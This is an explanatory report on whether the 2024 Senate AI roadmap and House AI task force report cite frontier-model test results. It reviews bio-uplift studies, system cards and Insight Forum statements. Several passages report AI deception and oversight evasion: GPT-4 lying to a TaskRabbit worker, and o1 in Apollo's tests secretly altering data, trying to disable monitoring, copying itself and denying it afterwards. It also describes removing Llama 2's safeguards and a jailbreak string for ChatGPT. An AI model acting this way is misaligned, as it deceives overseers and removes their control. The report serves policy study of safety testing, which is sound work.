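# Frontier AI Test Findings in the 2024 Senate AI Roadmap and House AI Task Force Report

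## The two congressional documents and how to check them for evidence

In 2024 bipartisan groups in both chambers of the US Congress published documents on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Four senators released a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May, and a task force of 24 House members released a much longer report on 17 December. By then AI developers and outside testers had published results on whether the most capable models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the models could deceive the people overseeing them. Those results bear on what Congress might want to regulate, so it matters whether either document includes any of them.

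The Senate roadmap, written by four senators who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, contains no test findings and does not name any AI model. The House report does discuss AI testing. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, list research on AI evaluation, and its standardization, among the task force's recommendations. These recommendations are not test results, but the report is about 250 pages long and could also contain findings.

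### Two bodies without the power to legislate

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, convened the Senate group in 2023. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) names the other three members as Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The group worked alongside the Senate's committees because the senators reasoned that AI did not fit neatly under any one committee. They began with three briefings for their colleagues in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. That autumn they held nine Insight Forums, closed-door meetings with a total of more than 150 invited experts, and the roadmap came out of those meetings. The policy text takes up 19 of the roadmap's 31 pages, and most of the rest is a list of who attended the forums and a paragraph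 on each forum.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group describes the contents of its roadmap as areas of consensus that merit consideration in the Senate, and warns that the list is not exhaustive. On the day of publication Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, told the Senate that committee chairs should use it as a foundation for bills: "It's the committees that do the legislating." He later called the chairs together and, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*, urged them to report out legislation, which means sending bills to the full Senate. The roadmap's wording fits that role, as the senators encourage, support and recognize. Even their most prominent number, at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation, is a goal they urge the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to meet,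 and the roadmap itself provided no funding.

On 20 February 2024, the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had each appointed twelve members to the House AI task force from the committees with a stake in AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The task force was asked to explore how Congress could keep the country ahead in AI innovation, consider what guardrails might protect the country against "current and emerging threats", and produce a comprehensive report with principles, recommendations and policy proposals. Obernolte holds a graduate degree in AI, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* (2024), and Lieu described himself in the announcement as a "recovering Computer Science major".

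Like the Senate group, the task force did not have to write a bill. Its work ended when it delivered its report, about two weeks before the 118th Congress expired. Kudrin and colleagues read the report as a starting point for policy in the 119th Congress. Neither document is law, so agencies don't have to carry out any part of either one, and later Congresses can ignore both.

Published accounts disagree on the length of the House report and the number of recommendations. Kudrin and colleagues give 273 pages and 85 recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), written three days after the report's publication, gives 253 pages and 89 recommendations. Both count 66 "key findings". There may have been more than one version of the file, so searching for a passage's wording is more reliable than using a page number. A key finding in the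 House report is a conclusion that the task force reached about a subject, and it need not involve a test of an AI model.

Neither mandate included a review of test evidence, which limits what we can conclude if the documents omit it. The senators could record consensus, and the House members could draft principles, without reading any technical evaluations.

### What counts as a test finding

The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Testers check these models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or evading human control. Developers usually publish their results in a system card (also called a model card), which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Because developers choose the tests and decide which results to publish,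 there is a case for outside evaluation as well. Outside evaluators include government institutes, non-profits and contractors. In 2024 the US government had its own institute, the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency.

A test finding is a reported result from testing an identified model, such as "Model A solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises." Recommendations, such as "Developers should check their models for hacking skill," don't count as test findings.

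Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. If the system refuses a request for dangerous instructions, a red-teamer might rephrase it as fiction, then as a chemistry exam, then in another language. If one version works, the developer learns that the safeguard can fail, but not how much the answer would help anyone, because the same instructions might be available in a library.

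Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. In an invented experiment, a hundred volunteers with no laboratory training each write a plan for a difficult procedure. Experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. Fifty volunteers have only the internet, and 10 of them (20%) write a plan that would work. The other fifty have the internet and a frontier model, and 15 of them (30%) succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Saying that the model made success 1.5 times as likely describes the same result but sounds more alarming.

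With groups this small, however, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −7 to 27 percentage points, so we can't rule out that the model was useless or even a hindrance. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 5 to 15 points, and the uplift would be hard to deny. A policymaker who hears only that "the model raised success by half" can't tell these two experiments apart.

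Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what existing technology already allows. It is broader than the uplift figure above in two ways. First, it compares the new model with everything people already have, not just the internet. Suppose a third group of fifty had used an older model that anyone can download, and 14 of them (28%) had succeeded. The new model would then add 10 percentage points over the internet alone but only 2 over the older model. Second, marginal risk includes the steps between a working plan and actual harm. If only one in a hundred people with a working plan could get the materials and carry it out, the new model would raise the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.2% to 0.3% relative to the internet, or one extra success in every thousand attempts. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be, and testing the model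 can't determine either.

### Five ways a passage can relate to evidence

"The report draws on evidence about AI risk" could describe a sentence that warns about AI-built bioweapons or one that gives the result of an experiment. A five-level scale distinguishes between them. The examples below are invented, and all cover the same subject so that they differ only in how they use evidence.

| Level | What the passage does | Invented example |
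|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asserts a risk without a source | "Advanced AI could help criminals break into hospital networks." |
| 2 | Calls for testing | "Developers should test advanced models for hacking ability before release." |
| 3 | Cites work on risks or test methods | "A university survey describes six ways to measure a model's hacking ability." |
| 4 | Reports a test finding | "In its developer's tests, Model A solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises without human help." |
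| 5 | Rests a recommendation on a test finding | "Because Model A solved 12 exercises where its predecessor solved 2, Congress should require testing before release." |

Passages near the border between two levels are the hardest to classify. "Studies show that chatbots can write malicious code" belongs at level 3 if a footnote cites the studies, and at level 1 otherwise. It doesn't reach level 4, though it may sound like it, because it identifies no model and gives no result that a reader could look up. A level 4 passage has to give the result itself. A footnote to a system card isn't enough, since a document may cite one only for a definition or to show that companies publish them.

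A passage is at level 5 rather than level 4 if the test finding is part of the stated reasoning for the recommendation. A finding and a recommendation may appear on the same page and be unrelated. One check is to delete the finding and see whether the recommendation loses any of its stated support. If it doesn't, the passage is at level 4.

A source can be named in the text instead of a footnote, which matters for the roadmap because it has no source notes. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group did name some sources this way. It credits the $32 billion figure to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, and it could have named a system card just as briefly. Elsewhere, the group says it is concerned by data on the mental health impact of social media but doesn't identify the data, so that statement is level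 1. There may well be good studies behind it, but the sentence doesn't give readers a way to find them.

A higher level does not mean that a claim is truer or a policy wiser. Many level 1 statements are correct, and a level 4 passage may describe a badly designed experiment. A finding that a model gave *no* measurable help counts as much as an alarming one. Some recommendations have little need of a finding. For example, the case for funding a government institute to run tests may be strongest when nobody has good results yet.

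### Citation and influence

The scale measures only what the text says, so it can miss a finding that shaped the text but was never cited. For example, a company's head of safety might tell a senator in a private meeting that the company's newest model did far better than expected on a hacking test. A month later, an aide might draft a line encouraging committees to think about testing before release. That line would be at level 2 because it doesn't mention the finding that prompted it.

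Senators had many chances to hear about test findings that the roadmap left out. Schumer, one of its authors, spoke of hundreds of meetings on top of the nine forums. If the classified briefing covered test results, the senators could not have printed them. The roadmap also leaves out a model that Schumer mentioned in a speech the day it was released. He told the Senate that Congress had to hurry because ChatGPT had that week released a model able to read facial expressions and translate speech in real time. This was news of a product launch, unrelated to dangerous capabilities, so it isn't evidence that he had heard about test findings. But it does show that the absence of a model's name from the roadmap tells us little about what its authors had heard.

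Citations can also overstate a finding's influence. Someone who settled on a recommendation long ago can look for a result to support it. The passage would still be rated level 5, because the scale is based on stated reasons, even though the finding changed nobody's mind.

Showing that a test finding influenced either document requires evidence from outside the final text. A witness's written statement might describe the finding in words that the document repeats. An aide might recall why a line was added, or an earlier draft might lack it. Dates can at least rule out some findings. A result first released in September 2024 could have reached the House task force in time, but it could have affected the roadmap only if someone had shared it privately before May. The appendices help a little: the roadmap's lists the participants in each forum and links to written statements, and the House report's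 covers the task force's events. But an attendance list shows only that someone had the chance to speak. A person who had spent the year testing models for hacking skill may have talked about research funding instead.

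## What published tests had found by May and December 2024

In the four months before the Senate roadmap came out on 15 May 2024, two groups of researchers published experiments on whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. Neither found a statistically significant effect. Those experiments, along with red-teaming reports from 2023, were the main public evidence the senators could have cited. When the House task force published its report on 17 December, it could also have cited OpenAI's system cards for two newer models, GPT-4o and o1. The o1 results were more worrying, and OpenAI had published them only twelve days earlier.

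### Red-teaming in 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI (2023) published a technical report on GPT-4, which included the *GPT-4 System Card*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered the weapons tests it described that month in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, so congressional staff could have learned about them without reading the report.

OpenAI's red-teamers tested whether GPT-4 could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions, and found that GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 added to the risk mainly by finding public but hard-to-find information and explaining it to non-experts. But many answers were too vague to use, and others contained errors that would have delayed an attacker.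 OpenAI gave no count of questions or hours in its account of these tests, so readers can't tell whether savings of several hours were typical or rare.

The hacking results were milder. Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails. They also found that it was poor at building working attacks and no better than existing tools at breaking into networks.

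OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money without human help. GPT-4 was ineffective at this. ARC had only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune the final version. During the tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. This shows that the model could produce a useful lie, but a single example can't establish how often it would.

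On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, another AI developer, published its own account of red-teaming, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, whose Rocco Casagrande later described the method in a written statement for the Insight Forums. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that an attacker would have to fill. According to Plushcap's summary of Anthropic's post, the models could produce accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level. This finding concerns the quality of the answers and does not measure uplift. Plushcap also reported that changes to training and filtering could reduce the harmful outputs.

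In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) of RAND, a policy research organization, also reported that AI could generate concerning text but left its effect on a real operation to future research.

### RAND's experiment

RAND announced its findings on 25 January 2024 in a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). For the final report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers in four fictional scenarios. Four teams, one per scenario, had only the internet. The other eight, two per scenario, also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

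Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One plan scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37 instead of the simple average of 2.88.

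Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 points, 0.22 lower than the 3.52 averaged by teams with only the internet. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a chatbot from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would be more than a fifth of the internet-only average, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit to attackers.

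Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with chatbots. Two of them had little experience of either biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. The third team was skilled at getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. That score is weak evidence about chatbots, because the team's records suggested that it did well by reading academic papers. Only four people graded the plan, and it skipped the formal group review, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

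The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. One of the two refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. RAND therefore tested what help an attacker would have received from the models in the summer of 2023 with their safeguards in place. A model with the same knowledge but weaker safeguards might have helped more.

No plan earned a satisfactory score, with or without a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' capabilities, but said they had not measured how far beyond. Walsh (2024) compared the RAND and OpenAI studies in the Bulletin that March. He thought a broader version of RAND's conclusion, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, might overstate the results because the experiment covered only planning.

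### OpenAI's experiment, and why a null result can mislead

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) six days after RAND's announcement. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

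With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4 is no help, because each average gain comes from comparing 25 people with 25 others, and OpenAI used a strict test of significance. It made 50 comparisons, using five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and perceived difficulty) for each of five tasks and two groups of people. With the usual 5% threshold, two or three of the 50 would look significant by luck even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If the correction covered all 50, a difference would count only if chance alone would produce it less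 than one time in a thousand.

The one-in-a-thousand threshold protects against false alarms but makes real effects easy to miss. Suppose GPT-4 helped so much that three-quarters of the people using it beat the average person without it. With 25 people per group and an ordinary 5% threshold, a one-sided test (the kind OpenAI used) would detect this effect about four times in five. With the one-in-a-thousand threshold, it would detect it less than one time in four, so the experiment would most likely report no significant difference.

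A non-significant result should therefore change our beliefs only slightly. Someone who thought an effect of this size and no effect were equally likely should still put the chance of the effect at about 44% if all they learn is that one such comparison was not significant. We also know that average accuracy scores rose in both groups. OpenAI says in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

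OpenAI would have needed about 65 people per group, or 260 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size assumed here under the strict threshold. It limited the number of participants partly because of cost and partly for safety, since every participant learns more about biological threats. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects. It also argued that missing a real danger can be far worse than a false alarm when a test is meant as a warning.

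None of this shows that GPT-4 was dangerous. The 0.88 gain may be partly due to chance, and a higher score on a written exercise doesn't show that someone could build a weapon. GPT-4 didn't make the answers more original or save any time. The lack of time savings seems to conflict with the hours saved in the 2023 system card, although the tasks in the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes each. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected, which suggests that a lack of laboratory skills and equipment hinders attackers more than a lack of information does.

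The gap between the biologists and the students is also hard to interpret. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their version did not refuse to answer.

Both experiments came out after the last Insight Forum in December 2023 but before the roadmap. Forum participants could have discussed the 2023 red-teaming from public documents, but the senators would have had to learn of the experimental results later. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 and a set of dangerous-capability evaluations from Google DeepMind also appeared before the roadmap. There were probably private results as well. Mouton and colleagues point out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order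 required companies deploying the most advanced AI tools to test whether those tools could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the federal government, but not to publish them.

### GPT-4o and o1

The new model that Schumer mentioned to the Senate on the day of the roadmap was evidently GPT-4o. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers access to it until late June 2024, so its system card came too late for the senators. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was public by October, in time for the House task force.

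Most of the published findings were reassuring. OpenAI rated GPT-4o before safeguards as low risk for hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and as borderline medium for persuasion. Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of copying itself and acquiring resources, although it completed some of the steps. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-4o on 86 longer tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4.

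OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o could persuade people. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve cases. To test the voice version, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in states where the Senate race was not competitive. Audio clips of the AI shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of a human, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect had almost disappeared.

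OpenAI (2024) published the o1 card on 5 December. It rated o1 medium for CBRN threats, the same rating as the earlier o1-preview, because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It also judged that o1 could not enable non-experts, who would lack hands-on laboratory skills. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* criticised the same claim about o1-preview, objecting that OpenAI was still developing the laboratory test that would have checked it directly. The rating mattered commercially because OpenAI's own rules barred it from releasing a model rated high after safeguards.

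OpenAI again rated o1 low risk for hacking, although the model solved 13% of professional-level exercises, compared with GPT-4o's 1%. The two results are not directly comparable because, for o1, OpenAI used a different set of exercises, allowed twelve attempts instead of ten, and doubled the number of times the model could use its tools in each attempt. OpenAI also reported that o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview, which solved 16%.

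Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported the results most likely to alarm a legislator. In earlier tests, Apollo had judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which it defined as gaming human oversight to achieve a goal. To test o1, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal strongly and then let it find evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. In 19% of cases in one test, o1 appeared to do a data-processing job as asked but secretly altered the data. In other tests, it tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of cases and to copy itself over a replacement model in 2%. GPT-4o did none of these things. When Apollo asked o1 about its actions, o1 almost always denied them or made up an explanation.

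Apollo built these situations to bring out scheming, so the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use. When o1 was not told to pursue its goal strongly, it altered the data in 6% of cases and tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1%. OpenAI's summary gives the rates without the number of trials, which makes the smaller rates hard to interpret. Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way because it was not yet good enough at acting on its own, but said it had not designed the tests to assess that risk directly.

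OpenAI looked for deception in more ordinary conditions by having another model check about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to artificial prompts. The checker flagged 0.17% of them. In many of these, o1-preview had made up references or withheld information because of a company policy it had imagined. OpenAI found no case where the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

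METR's tests of o1 show how much a result can depend on the tester's effort. When METR first connected an early version of the model to a simple program that let it use tools and take several steps, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. That result was falsely reassuring. After METR adapted the program, o1 beat the best public model and performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, with causes such as misusing the tools.

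It is also somewhat unclear which model these tests describe. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that much of the card covered versions other than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI had written that the model it released might score somewhat differently from the near-final version it tested.

The US and UK government institutes also tested o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their results out of the card. The institutes published them separately, probably on 18 December, a day after the House report. If so, the task force could have seen them only in private. The institutes' joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had appeared in November, early enough to cite. Government scientists were also running tests that hadn't yet produced results. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, reported that Los Alamos National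 Laboratory had been studying since July how GPT-4o could assist with biological lab work.

### Reassuring, alarming and inconclusive findings

| Published | Tests | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI on GPT-4 | Alarming on faster weapons research; reassuring on hacking and self-copying |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic on biology | Alarming on expert-level knowledge, but no measure of uplift |
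| 25 January 2024 | Mouton and colleagues on attack plans | Inconclusive on uplift; reassuring on the quality of the plans |
| 31 January 2024 | OpenAI on GPT-4 and biology | Inconclusive, with average accuracy higher with GPT-4 |
| **15 May 2024** | **Senate roadmap** | |
| By October 2024 | OpenAI on GPT-4o | Mostly reassuring; persuasion borderline |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI on o1, with Apollo and METR | Alarming on help for experts and on deception; reassuring on hacking |
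| **17 December 2024** | **House report** | |
| Probably 18 December 2024 | US and UK institutes on o1 | Too late to cite |

In May 2024, a senator could have cited RAND to play down the danger or the hours saved in the GPT-4 card to stress it. Both findings were real, but experiments like RAND's deserve more weight than the hours saved because they had randomly assigned comparison groups. A fair summary would have been that the models of 2023 sometimes gave dangerous information, but nobody had shown or ruled out that they made an attack more feasible.

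That summary was out of date by December. OpenAI itself now said a model could help experts with part of the work of reproducing a biological threat, and Apollo had recorded o1 deceiving people in tests where GPT-4o had not. There was still little evidence of real-world harm. The task force had less than two weeks to consider these findings, and a report that long was presumably nearly finished by then.

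The 2024 results, including GPT-4o's 1% score on professional hacking exercises and RAND's null result, do not describe what current models can do. In early 2025 OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated that model medium for autonomy, up from low for o1. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift in a small controlled study, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further, arguing that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) extended the concern to models that anyone can download. By 2026 developers had moved on to much more capable systems.

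## How evidence reached senators in the Insight Forums

Senators met 17 invited experts on 6 December 2023 for the eighth Insight Forum, on catastrophic risks from AI. One of the experts, Rocco Casagrande, had spent much of that year testing whether chatbots could help someone build a biological weapon, and he sent the senators a written account of his findings. The roadmap, published five months later, summarizes the forum in five sentences, none of which mentions biology.

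### What each step left on the record

By June 2023, Schumer was planning a forum on "guarding against doomsday scenarios," Nextgov reported in *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). According to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), he wanted a new format because he did not think the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was enough.

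Almost nothing about the three briefings that summer is public. Miller and colleagues describe them as off the record, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group says only that they revealed broad bipartisan interest in AI and a need for more discussion.

The senators wanted each forum to include companies that build or use AI, suppliers of hardware and software, and people from universities and civil society. The roadmap's appendix lists 174 entries for experts across the nine forums, and five people appear twice, so 169 experts attended. (Miller and colleagues counted only two repeat guests.) The working group also invited every senator and relevant staff, but the appendix doesn't list which of them came, so we can't tell who heard a particular argument.

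The experts had little time to speak. The nine forums took place on six days, and Schumer opened the sixth forum by announcing two one-hour sections, according to Vote Smart's *Statements From The Sixth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (2023). With 16 experts attending, each had at most seven and a half minutes on average.

Written statements allowed more detail. The organizers asked participants for up to five pages in advance, according to Bourgon (2023) in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. Schumer's office then published the statements it had. For the eighth forum, its *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of the 17 participants. The two without statements are Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security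 and Emerging Technology.

Earlier forums also received statements. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) gave the second forum five policy recommendations on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Brooks) presented the views of Stability AI, a developer of open models, to the seventh. The second forum was about innovation and the seventh was about transparency and copyright, so the eighth was the most natural place to present tests of dangerous capabilities.

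The discussions are the least documented part of the forums. Senators moderated them and published no transcripts, so accounts come from participants and reporters. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), Schumer began the eighth forum by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) would be disastrous for humanity. One participant called this "kind of surreal" and told Axios that estimates varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer said afterwards that some participants had been less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected.

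A p(doom) gives a senator someone's opinion without the basis for it. Two people can both say 10%, one because of experiments and the other because of a hunch. Ng (2023), who runs the investment firm AI Fund, warned in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, prepared for the same meeting, that assessing AI risk requires something better than appealing to authority and averaging people's opinions.

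### The argument over Llama 2

The best-known exchange about dangerous capabilities took place at the first forum, on 13 September 2023. The Washington Post reported it, citing people familiar with the discussion. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, said his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safeguards from Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download. He said the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

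Published research soon supported what Harris said about the safeguards. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the eighth forum that removing Llama 2's protections had taken little effort and a few hundred dollars, and linked to a paper. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science, UC Berkeley*, Russell (2023) cited another paper on undoing the safety training of Llama 2's chat version.

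But a model without safeguards can still be wrong, so Harris's account doesn't show that the instructions would have worked. Nor does it show that they would have helped someone who already had a search engine. Zuckerberg's reply, an argument about marginal risk, was just as untested. Even if every fact is online somewhere, a novice might not be able to find the right ones, recognize them as correct and put them together.

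To settle this, someone would have had to run an uplift experiment with three groups: one with only the internet, one that also had the ordinary Llama 2, and one that also had the stripped version. If people with the stripped model did no better than people with only the internet, Zuckerberg would have been right. If the stripped model's users did much better than people with the ordinary model, the safeguards would have been useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the experiment would have needed about 290 people per group.

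Senators heard a claim and a rebuttal, with no way to tell who was right. The experiments published the following January didn't answer the question either, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 and RAND left its chatbots' safeguards in place. Both companies that had published red-teaming of biological risks were represented at the forum that day, Anthropic by Jack Clark and OpenAI by Sam Altman. The roadmap's paragraph on the first forum doesn't mention the exchange. It records that everyone agreed the government had an important role in fostering innovation and setting guardrails.

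### Casagrande's results

The table below places ten of the eighth forum's fifteen statements on the five-level scale. Of the ten, only *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) describes dangerous-capability tests that its author had worked on.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked each of its several dozen questions about biological weapons at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones accurately nearly every time.

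"At least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet, since a model that gets a question right one time in four has a 94% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. A novice might not be able to pick out the correct answer, though an expert might. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models could produce than of who could have used it.

Gryphon also looked at how fast the models were improving. It put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that simulated the models' performance several months or a year earlier, and those versions did significantly worse. Casagrande told the senators that a year earlier he would probably have judged the risk to be low. A year later, he wrote, models that could truly help an attacker might already exist. This trend may have mattered more to legislators than any single score, since a law can take years to pass. But he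 gave no success rates and named no models, so his statement doesn't show how fast the models were improving.

Casagrande also described what was evidently an early version of RAND's findings, since his company had collaborated on the experiment. He reported that teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but that the teams did not differ significantly on the scientific side. He called these results preliminary because there were few teams. The combined scores that RAND published seven weeks later showed no significant difference. A senator who read Casagrande's statement but not the RAND report would have been more worried than the final results justified.

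He acknowledged that nobody had run a comparison large enough to establish how much chatbots could help someone misuse biology. Titus (2023), a life sciences researcher at the University of Southern California, made the same complaint from a more sceptical position in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*. He had talked to many people who were red-teaming chatbots for biological risks, and all the assessments he had seen suggested that the models could pull together useful information. Each time, he had asked how much of that information was already on the internet, and as far as he knew nobody had made the comparison. He apparently hadn't heard about the RAND experiment that Casagrande was describing to the same forum. He also warned that restricting AI out of fear could lead to deaths by delaying new drugs.

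### What the companies and the other experts wrote

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published test results by then, but their representatives did not include those results in their statements. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), Anthropic's chief science officer, described the company's research and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. He wrote twice that current systems posed no "imminent concern". He did not mention the biological red-teaming that Anthropic had commissioned from Casagrande's company.

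Anthropic's chief executive had already raised the subject at an open Senate hearing on 25 July, for which he submitted *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported his warning that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons. Kaplan's reassurance doesn't contradict Casagrande, who also thought the models could not yet truly help an attacker. But a senator who read only Kaplan would not have learned that the company had run these tests, or that its contractor expected the next generation of models to make fewer of the mistakes that limited the current one.

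In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), Mądry wanted to move the debate about catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to measurements. He said OpenAI planned to measure persuasion, hacking, CBRN threats and models' ability to act on their own, but he gave no measurements. He mentioned that OpenAI releases system cards but reported nothing from the GPT-4 card, which had been public for nearly nine months.

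Two academics who had not done the testing gave senators the clearest results for named models. Besides the Llama 2 finding, Bengio told senators that researchers had found a sequence of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions it would normally refuse. Russell reported that an exercise with students at MIT had shown how easily chatbots gave detailed advice on pathogens despite their safeguards. He also described a demonstration where a member of the UK's AI Safety Institute had a chatbot carry out a phishing attack on a fictional student. He did not name the chatbots in either case.

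Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, argued mainly from theory. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He proposed requiring companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute. He pointed out that Biden's executive order was ambiguous about whether developers had to run tests or only report the ones they ran. Requiring only reports would give companies a reason not to test.

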